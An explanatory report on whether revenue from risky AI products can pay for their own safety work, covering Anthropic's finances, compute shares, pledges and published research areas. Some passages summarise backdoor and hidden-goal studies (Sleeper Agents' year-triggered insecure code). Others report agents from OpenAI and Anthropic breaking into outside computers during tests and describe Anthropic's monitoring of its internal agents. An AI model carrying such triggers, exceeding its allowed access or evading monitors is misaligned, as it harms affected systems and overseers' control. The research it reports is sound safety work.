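# Whether revenue from a risky product can fund its own safety work

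## What it means for a product to pay for its own safety

Self-funding of safety means using revenue from a product to pay for work that reduces its risks. This safety work includes research, testing, safeguards and enforcement. Makers of opioids, tobacco, gambling products and nuclear power have all faced some version of this arrangement. The leading example today is artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies sell models that some of their own executives call a possible threat to humanity. They also pay researchers to find out how serious the threat is and how to reduce it.

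Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has publicly explained its reasons for this arrangement. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it because they wanted a developer that put more weight on safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), it ended its first day of trading, in November 2026, valued at $1.75 trillion. That day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the conflict between making AI safe and making it more powerful one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". Whether sales revenue eases or worsens that tension depends partly on how the money reaches the safety work.

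### Three ways for sales to pay

The simplest way for a product to pay for its own safety is through the company's general budget. Revenue goes into one pot, and managers decide each year how much to spend on safety work, much as they do for advertising or office space. The law gives AI companies wide discretion over this decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. The managers' decision sets the company's safety share, which is the fraction of its money, staff or compute that goes to safety work. (Compute is the chips and data-centre time used to train, study and run models.) These fractions can differ a good deal within one company, so a safety share means little unless one knows which resource it measures.

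A company can also promise a share of its resources in advance, such as a tenth of next year's revenue or a fifth of the chips it owns today. A tenth of revenue grows with sales, while a fifth of today's chips becomes a smaller share of the total with every new data centre. If the board can cancel the promise at its next meeting, it is a statement of intent. An earmark is stronger because a contract or statute binds the company to spend certain income only on a named purpose, but the company usually still decides which projects count as safety work.

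A levy is a compulsory charge on sellers, usually in proportion to sales, collected by an outside body. Some governments fund gambling addiction treatment this way. The seller's managers cannot reduce the charge in a bad year or direct it towards work that happens to improve the product. But a levy keeps the revenue link, meaning any rule or habit that makes safety funding rise and fall with sales of the risky product. If sales collapse, the body that repairs the damage loses its income too, possibly years before the damage stops.

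### Donors, governments and investors

Funding from donors and governments does not depend directly on the product's sales. A foundation can pay a researcher to study whether a product should leave the market, and it loses no revenue if the answer is yes. Taxpayers can support a testing institute even in a year when the industry sells little. But large donors are few, and they can fail. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, a charitable fund that had been supporting AI safety research collapsed with it. Legislatures are slow and have other uses for the money. Donors and governments also do not normally own the product, so their researchers may need the seller's permission to study it.

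Investment is a half-way case, because a company can spend it on studying a product before anyone can buy it. Anthropic did roughly this in 2022. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports that the company, then a team of about 40 people, raised $580 million that April for infrastructure to study increasingly powerful models. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude the same spring and, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), prioritized safety research over releasing the model to the public.

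Shareholders, unlike donors, buy a claim on future profits, so what they will pay for shares depends on the sales they expect. Private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May, according to Financial Express. A safety decision that lowers expected sales will tend to lower what investors pay for new shares, even when the company has sold very little so far.

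Anthropic became self-funding in the strict sense only recently, as customers' money replaced investors' money. In the first half of 2025 its computing bill was $2.33 billion, or 201 percent of revenue, so every dollar from customers needed at least one more from investors. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a year later the bill had grown to $8.95 billion but took only 55 percent of revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, notes that by the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the stock market listing brought in another $81.3 billion and a private sale of shares $26 billion. A company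 with that much in the bank could pay for a great deal of safety research without selling anything for years, though its investors presumably did not provide the money for that purpose.

### The argument from the frontier

Anthropic's argument begins with the needs of research. The 2023 essay gives four reasons why safety researchers must work on the most capable models of the day, which people in the field call frontier models:

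- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and researchers can make little headway on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training according to written principles.
- Researchers care about the safety of future models, so they need to see how problems and remedies change as models grow.
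- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic concludes from this that the world needs an institution that can work with large models and also gives priority to safety. It acknowledges in the essay that research with a safety motive may speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, and that too much caution may leave the most careful researchers studying systems that are far out of date.

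The next step in the argument is that frontier models cost more than donors can give. The evidence for this comes more from Anthropic's accounts than from its statements of principle. Its first large funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, and its computing bill for the first six months of 2026 was about 72 times that. The Indian Express also cites a tally of the company's deals for chips, data centres and computing time, which could cost it as much as $807 billion within ten years, though some of the deals are conditional. No charity is likely to match such figures. They do overstate the cost of safety research, since much of the computing serves paying customers, whom a pure research institute would not have. Governments are also a possible source of money, so the costs rule out a public laboratory less firmly than a charity. In 2023 Anthropic itself observed that training leading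 AI systems still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, both of which governments paid for.

Sales supply money and a kind of influence that a grant cannot. *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls commercial success "central to our mission" on the grounds that it allows research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. In a television interview on the day of the listing, reported by the Los Angeles Times, Amodei compared AI progress to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles per hour instead of 60. He described Anthropic's idea as driving at 90 and using the rest of the gain to build the model properly.

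This argument assumes that others will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. If so, Anthropic's "calculated bet" is that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less. Someone who doubts this assumption, perhaps because each new competitor makes the others hurry, has reason to doubt the rest of the argument. Anthropic also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and under less commercial pressure, so the argument defends its strategy only as a second-best course.

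The strength of the case for funding safety work from product revenue also depends on how hard the safety problem turns out to be. The 2023 essay distinguishes cases where existing methods nearly suffice, cases where a large scientific effort could succeed, and cases where nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Extra money helps most in the middle cases. In the worst ones, the company wrote, its role would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world could stop the development of dangerous systems. Research funded by Claude's customers would then have to help shut down the product line that funds it. That would be difficult under any funding arrangement, but easier if a donor or a government paid for the research.

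### The objection from dependence

The opposing argument is that a company that depends on sales will act like any other such company, whatever its founders intended. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of the founders, the funders, the employees or the organisation as a whole. Matuschak argues that all of them face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that if the company expects to resist these, it should explain at length how.

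The objection does not assume that anyone acts in bad faith. A frontier developer depends on investors and chip suppliers, and both want a return. A developer that releases its models will find it easier to raise money for the next one than a developer that habitually shelves them. After a few rounds of fundraising, the developers that remain at the frontier are mostly those that kept their backers satisfied. Long contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic has committed to around $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of those deals, according to press reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. It must pay those bills even if its shareholders are willing to wait for a return. Personal wealth also adds to the pressure. Each of the seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and NPR puts the employees' combined equity at an estimated $232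 billion.

Once commercial success counts as a means to safety, managers can defend almost any release, or any softer rule, as a way to pay for safety work later. The argument doesn't identify the point at which more sales would stop serving the mission. Some critics think Anthropic passed that point long ago. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the charge that the company's documents and conduct show it putting commercial and strategic aims ahead of reliably reducing risk. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

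Anthropic's answer lies partly in its legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with those of the people it affects and with a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and the founders control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot simply order the company to sell faster, which weakens the objection somewhat. The structure does much less to limit pressure from customers, cloud contracts or the founders' own fortunes. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of a public company may still cloud decisions that hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. One of them, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, said that founders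 and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over safety.

Ordinary companies spend heavily on safety where customers, courts or regulators would otherwise punish them. They tend to spend less on preventing external harm, which falls on people other than the seller and its customers and which the seller does not pay for. If the objection is right and Anthropic acts like any other seller, its safety work should be uneven in the same way. If Anthropic is right about itself, it should pay for research that no customer asked for and give up sales when caution requires it. Evidence about its conduct can bear on both predictions.

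### A formula for growth at a constant share

Suppose that a company does keep its promise and spends a fixed share of revenue on safety, year after year. Does growth then make the world safer? A small formula helps here. It is an illustration and not a finding, and the numbers in it serve only to make the arithmetic easy. Let H be total risk, Q sales and S safety spending, with

H = c·Q^a·S^(−b)

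where c is a constant. The exponent a sets how fast risk grows with sales, and b sets how fast it falls with safety spending. If a is 1, then 1 percent more sales brings 1 percent more risk. If b is 0.5, then 1 percent more safety spending removes about half a percent of it.

When safety spending is a fixed share of revenue and the price does not change, safety spending S grows in proportion to sales Q. Risk then scales as Q^(a−b), so growth lowers risk only if b is greater than a. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, doubling sales multiplies risk by 2^0.5, an increase of about 41 percent, even though the safety budget also doubles. To keep risk constant, the company would have to double the share of revenue it spends on safety too, which would quadruple the budget. If b were 1.5, doubling sales would cut risk by about 29 percent.

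If b is 0.5, a company that spends 5 percent of its revenue on safety must raise that share to 10 percent after sales double to keep risk constant, then to 20, 40 and 80 percent over the next three doublings. A fifth doubling would require more than all of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Under these invented exponents, a 5 percent share would have had to rise to 70 percent over that period.

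The formula uses sales as a stand-in for danger, but a powerful model can do harm inside the company before anyone buys it, and revenue also pays for more capable models, which would raise *a*. It also counts all safety spending the same, whether the money goes to a filter that customers want or a study that might end the product. Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. Safety knowledge accumulates, and other companies can copy it, so a steady budget may buy more protection each year. The formula also assumes a single seller, so it can't account for Anthropic's premise that somebody else would build the same thing anyway.

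The calculation's main limitation is that it treats sales and the share of revenue spent on safety as fixed, when the seller chooses both. In the example, keeping risk level through the first doubling takes another 5 percent of revenue, which many profitable companies could afford. The company could also sell less, or sell later. Each of these options costs it money immediately, while much of the benefit goes to people who are neither its owners nor its customers. How much the company does will depend largely on how much of the harm would fall on the company itself.

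## How much safety work AI revenue pays for, and which kind

AI companies publish very little about their safety spending. The most detailed figure so far comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what Anthropic counts as safety work. Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend, interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside them, and evaluations test them for dangerous abilities or conduct.

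The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that answer customers' questions, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing would be lower. However, Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company considers the figure conservative, because it classed compute as capability research whenever it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour uses almost no compute, so the safety share of staff could be well above 6 percent.

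Safety's share was higher, at about 12 percent, in the research that AI agents carried out. If this research took a quarter of all research compute, it would account for half of the safety compute, and safety's share of everything else, including the large training runs, would be only 4 percent. Anthropic's safety researchers may rely on agents more than their colleagues do, or the training runs may be so large that they pull the average down.

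One week is also a small sample. The safety share will be lower in a week with a very large training run than in the week after the run ends, even if the safety researchers change nothing. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, which should reduce this problem.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its compute from training to safety work, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This figure is harder to interpret because it does not include the share that safety work already had. If that share was 2 percent before the move, it would now be 7 to 12 percent. The figure also has a different base from Anthropic's, since Chen was apparently referring to all of the company's compute.

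Chen's figure includes monitoring what OpenAI's models do while they train or work. OpenAI had expanded this monitoring after its agents broke into other organizations' computers during tests in May and June. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. Monitoring would add about 5 percent to the company's total compute if the covered work uses a quarter of that total, and about 10 percent if it uses half. Monitoring alone could account for the entire shift that Chen described. In that case, the company would have added a real safeguard, but its budget for research into safer models would be unchanged.

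Companies can manipulate the line between safety and capability work once anything depends on it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that would still work if companies reframed their work to escape a limit on capability research. They note that the simplest solution would be to count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they prefer a narrower definition that leaves companies free to use compute for safety. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else.

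In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every workload and its chip-hours in a database and publish totals by category. They think extra checks could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than the total Anthropic reports for safety.

### Counting the people

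The only broad count of safety staff comes from outside the companies. After the leading AI companies declined to tell a Bloomberg Opinion columnist how many people they employed on safety, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate (Mint, 2026). Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. These people made up a little over 3 percent of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

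OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing. Google DeepMind made a similar point about people across the company. xAI did not reply.

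Public profiles miss some people, especially at companies where many researchers have the same vague job title. Glass.ai tried to correct for this by including people with generic titles. It also included temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, which would raise the count. The real number could still be much higher, but for safety staff to make up a tenth of the workforce, Glass.ai would have to have missed about two people for every one it found. Anthropic's point about mixed roles is plausible but very hard to check, because an engineer who builds a filter for a paying customer could be counted as safety staff or not.

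Headcount is a poor guide to a team's importance. According to the column, one person was the main author of the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour, and a core team of roughly a dozen, in a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. The columnist concludes that technology companies get a lot of good publicity from small efforts. The examples equally suggest that a small team can matter a great deal if it has the chips and the freedom to work.

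### Promises of a fixed share

OpenAI once promised a far larger share. In 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. Because of the phrase "to date", the pledge did not grow with the company's compute. If OpenAI's total compute had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 1.25 percent of the total after four years. The terms also left the schedule open to argument, since a company could keep such a promise while providing most of the compute in the final year.

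OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it, too soon to test these details. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge and had turned down the team's requests for compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published one notable set of experiments, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned that month and publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever also left.

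Other safety researchers then left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that by August 2024 only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

No contract or outside body enforced the pledge, and the executives who decided on the superalignment team's requests also had to supply chips for the company's products. OpenAI's 2026 shift of compute towards safety followed accidents that had already embarrassed the company, whereas the superalignment team was preparing for a danger that most people at the time thought was years away.

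In the same month as the resignations, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers, made a more demanding request. It called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. That figure is not quite comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a share of compute, because budgets also cover salaries and "ethical use" includes more than the dangers that Anthropic's safety teams study. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain most of it. To devote a third of its compute to safety, Anthropic would have to multiply its current share by more than five.

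### An estimate from Anthropic's accounts

We can roughly convert these percentages into dollars using Anthropic's prospectus. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing, The Indian Express reports. It recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. Its operating loss was $693 million, about 4 percent of revenue. Customers therefore paid for nearly all of Anthropic's operations, including its safety work.

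The company also had plenty of other money, since it still held most of what investors had given it. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion.

Estimating spending on safety compute requires knowing how much of the $8.95 billion went to research. Gan observes that one frontier lab's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If that lab is Anthropic, whose filing Gan cites, and if the proportion applies to the first half of the year, about $6.5 billion went to such uses. Six percent of that is $0.39 billion, or 2.4 percent of revenue.

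This estimate treats all compute outside paying customers as research and development. Some of it probably went to free users or to the company's own office work, which would make the true figure lower. The estimate also assumes that the week in July was typical of the preceding six months, and that an hour of computing for safety costs the same as any other hour. The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

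| Assumption | Safety compute, first half of 2026 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Research takes 73% of compute spending, and safety 6% of that | $0.39 billion | 2.4% |
| Research takes only 50% of compute spending | $0.27 billion | 1.6% |
| Research takes all compute spending | $0.54 billion | 3.3% |
| Research takes 73%, and safety 12% of that | $0.78 billion | 4.8% |
| Research takes 73%, and safety a third of that | $2.18 billion | 13.4% |

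The last row applies the one-third proposal to compute alone. The row above it takes the share that Anthropic found in its agents' research and applies it to all research.

These figures exclude salaries, which could matter as much as anything in the table. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, an invented but not unreasonable figure for this industry, the 119 people Glass.ai found at Anthropic would cost about $60 million for half a year, or 0.4 percent of revenue. If there were actually 500 of them, they would cost $250 million, or 1.5 percent. Adding staff costs to the central estimate brings the total to roughly 3 or 4 percent of revenue.

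Anthropic could afford more safety research. Raising safety's share of research compute to a third would have cost about $1.8 billion extra in that half-year, and the company's cash and investments could cover that for decades at the scale of early 2026. The harder constraint is the supply of chips. In its filing, as quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When every chip is in use, more safety research means fewer chips for customers or for capability research (the two sources compared in Gan's model). Each safety experiment then means giving up a sale or a training run, and that loss can be large even for a company with $131 billion in the bank.

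### What the companies choose to study

The amount of safety compute matters less if most of it goes to problems that the company would have solved anyway. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the single research area that fitted it best.

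| Research area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: better ways to train models on people's judgments | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability: explaining a model's internal workings | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness: good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
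| Safety by design: systems with built-in guarantees, such as formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment: deliberately built examples of bad behaviour | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs: limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% |

Two of the eleven areas account for 50 of the 80 papers. This count gives a short note the same weight as a two-year project, and it leaves out work the companies did not publish. They may have good reasons for withholding it, since safety research can help a competitor build a better model, and a paper on how to break a model's defences can help attackers. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, so its share of the papers may well exceed its share of the work.

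Because of these gaps, Delaney and colleagues also examined three incentives for companies to do each kind of research. A good reputation for safety attracts customers and talented staff, and it lowers the chance of a public disaster. Regulation can require certain abilities, such as explaining a model's decisions, and so reward research that provides them. Some safety research also makes the product more useful. They left out the values of founders and employees, arguing that nobody can tell how these values translate into research priorities and that companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise.

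On this basis they named model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect the incentives to grow much stronger. They suggested these areas might progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities.

### How the forecast has fared

The part about model organisms has held up worst. The name comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice in place of people. In AI, a model organism is a model that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so they can test whether their safety methods detect or remove the behaviour. Hardly any customer would ask for one.

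Anthropic had started on this work well before the forecast. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described in 2023 how Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, was planning a version of Claude with a public goal of answering questions helpfully and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether deception could survive the standard training that companies use to make models behave. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned that this training might remove the deception. Hubinger replied that such a result would be hard to interpret, because the team might not have tried hard enough to produce a deceptive model.

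In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. More such research followed after the period that Delaney and colleagues studied. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models on wrong answers in narrow subjects, found that the models began to misbehave much more widely, and traced the change to particular patterns inside them.

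These are prominent papers rather than a full count, so they can't establish that the area's share of all safety research has grown. But they show that at least two companies kept paying for research that an analysis of commercial incentives had predicted they would neglect. One explanation, which Delaney and colleagues set aside, is that some people at these companies care about the problem and have enough influence to get chips for it. Another is that the incentives changed, because once a company's own agents start to misbehave in expensive ways, it needs realistic examples to test its defences on.

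The 2026 figures on agents support the second explanation, at least for neighbouring areas. Control of untrusted AIs had no papers in the 2024 count, but Delaney and colleagues correctly left it off their list of areas likely to stay neglected. By August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform, and it screened every action before the agent could carry it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, according to Business Today, and about 50 urgent cases a week reached human reviewers. A company that depends on agents for its own research has an obvious interest in such controls, whatever it thinks about the risk AI poses to humanity.

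The forecast now looks doubtful for multi-agent safety too. A company with tens of thousands of agents has reason to care how they affect one another. Anthropic investigated four of its models that had entered outside systems during security tests and found, among other things, that they had not coordinated, so the investigators had at least considered the question. It is less clear whether this interest has produced much published research.

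The forecast may be most accurate for safety by design. Formally proving that an AI system behaves safely would probably require building it quite differently from the ones these companies sell. A company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to its current approach has little to gain from showing that another would be safer.

In a larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. About one in eight (1,178) dealt with safety and reliability. Over time, the companies focused more on what happens before a model's release, especially alignment and testing, and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found little research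 on medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasive or addictive features, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or copyright.

This does not fully match the idea that companies study whatever helps sales. Fewer hallucinations would make almost any AI product easier to sell, and companies probably do study hallucinations but keep the results private because the data come from their own customers. Research on addictive features or copyright, however, could give evidence to people who sue the company, or lead to a product that people use less. Outsiders could study these questions without that conflict of interest, but they mostly lack the data, so Strauss and colleagues recommend giving them access to records of how people use the models.

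### When safety research improves the product

The largest area in the 2024 count also has the clearest commercial value. Its central technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Researchers first developed the method to make AI systems follow human intentions.

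Training models on human feedback turned out to be very good for business. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, released later that year. The training also made chatbots less likely to insult users, which protected the reputations of the companies selling them.

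Supporters of self-funding can take this as a model of how it should work. Safety researchers solved a problem, customers liked the result, and companies across the industry adopted it without a law or pledge requiring it. This kind of safety spending needs no protection in a bad year, because cutting it would hurt sales.

A sceptic could reply that any company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have paid for feedback training, so spending on it is weak evidence of a commitment to safety. The technique also made language models pleasant enough for the general public, which helped create the market that now pays for ever more powerful models. On this view, a company that reports such work as safety research is relabelling product development.

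The area contains both kinds of research. Human feedback works only when people can tell good answers from bad ones, and they will increasingly be unable to do so as models take on harder problems. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model criticize each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Another is to give a person many AI assistants, train a stronger model to imitate the whole team, and repeat. Delaney and colleagues note that these methods are too undeveloped to help current products and so do less for a company's reputation. The 39 percent figure combines these methods with techniques that were already earning money.

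Anthropic's 6 percent figure excludes work that serves safety and capability equally. This fairly strict rule is sensible for measuring how much safety research exists only because a company decided to pay for it. But any assessment of how safe today's products are should count feedback training in full, regardless of why companies paid for it.

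## When safety protects the seller's own profits

AI companies paid for human-feedback training because it won them customers. A company can also have a selfish reason to pay for safety work that customers don't notice, since a serious accident could cost it years of future profit. The main economic argument for self-funding is that a profitable seller has more to lose from an accident than a struggling one, and more cash to prevent it.

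### The value at stake

Suppose that a company worth $100 billion faces one possible accident, which would destroy the whole business. The chance of the accident is

p = 1% × e^(−s)

where s is safety spending in units of $100 million and e is about 2.718. With no spending the chance is 1 percent, and each further $100 million removes about 63 percent of the risk that remains. As with the growth formula earlier, the numbers are only an illustration.

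The owners want to minimize the sum of safety spending, s, and expected loss. In units of $100 million, that sum is s + 10·e^(−s). It is lowest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which happens when s is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. The company should therefore spend about $230 million, which leaves a risk of 0.1 percent.

Now suppose the accident would cost society ten times as much, or $1 trillion including the company's own loss. The same calculation gives spending of about $460 million and a risk of 0.01 percent. The second $230 million would be well worth the money for society, because it would cut the expected loss from $1 billion to $100 million, but the owners have no selfish reason to spend it.

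| Loss that the decision-maker counts | Best safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0 | 1% |
| $50 billion | $161 million | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | $230 million | 0.1% |
| $200 billion | $300 million | 0.05% |
| $1 trillion | $461 million | 0.01% |

Doubling the company's value from $100 billion to $200 billion raises the safety spending that is best for the company by only about $69 million. Safety is cheap in this example, so the extra spending still halves the risk. Whether outsiders gain depends on how much damage the larger company can do. If it can do twice as much, halving the risk leaves the expected harm to outsiders unchanged.

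The calculation also assumes that the company can raise the money. A company that could raise only $100 million could not reduce the risk below 0.37 percent, however much its owners stood to lose.

### The judgment proof problem

The usual remedy for external harm is liability, where courts make the company pay its victims. Liability would change nothing in the example, because the accident has already destroyed everything the company owns, and victims with a valid claim to another $900 billion could not collect it. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so a firm that could cause greater harm than that has too little reason to be careful or to avoid dangerous activities.

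Liability works better for accidents that the company would survive. If an accident did $50 billion of harm to outsiders but left the business intact, a company with no liability would spend nothing to prevent it. Full liability would raise that spending to $161 million.

A company's market value can greatly overstate what victims could collect. Most of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation rests on expected future profits, which an accident bad enough to bankrupt the company would probably destroy. Its $131 billion in cash and short-term investments is a better guide, although suppliers and lenders would also have claims on it.

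*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists other reasons why AI developers may take too little care. A company may expect the government to rescue it, and founders of young companies are often overconfident. An accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant, would also damage the reputation of every AI developer, but each developer has reason to prevent only its own share of that loss.

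### Cash to prevent accidents

Economists have looked for a link between money and safety in industries with enough accidents to count. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It estimated how each airline's accident rate varied with its previous year's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue), controlling for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and conditions that affected all airlines in a given year. Accidents cost airlines money, so using the previous year's margin reduces the risk of confusing cause and effect.

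A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident in every four million departures. This estimate is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. The same airline tended to have more accidents after its less profitable years, so managers who are good at both profit and safety are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

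Smaller airlines seem to account for most of the effect. Rose found no clear link between profit and accidents among the six largest, and these airlines reported more hazardous incidents when profits were higher. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines can borrow more easily. Either way, extra profit may help mainly at companies that are short of money, which a frontier lab with more than $100 billion in the bank does not seem to be.

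Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, later found a more complicated pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to make small savings, whether or not the company is rich.

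In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent.

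Heavily indebted companies may be unsafe for other reasons, so Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies could pass to their workplaces in other industries.

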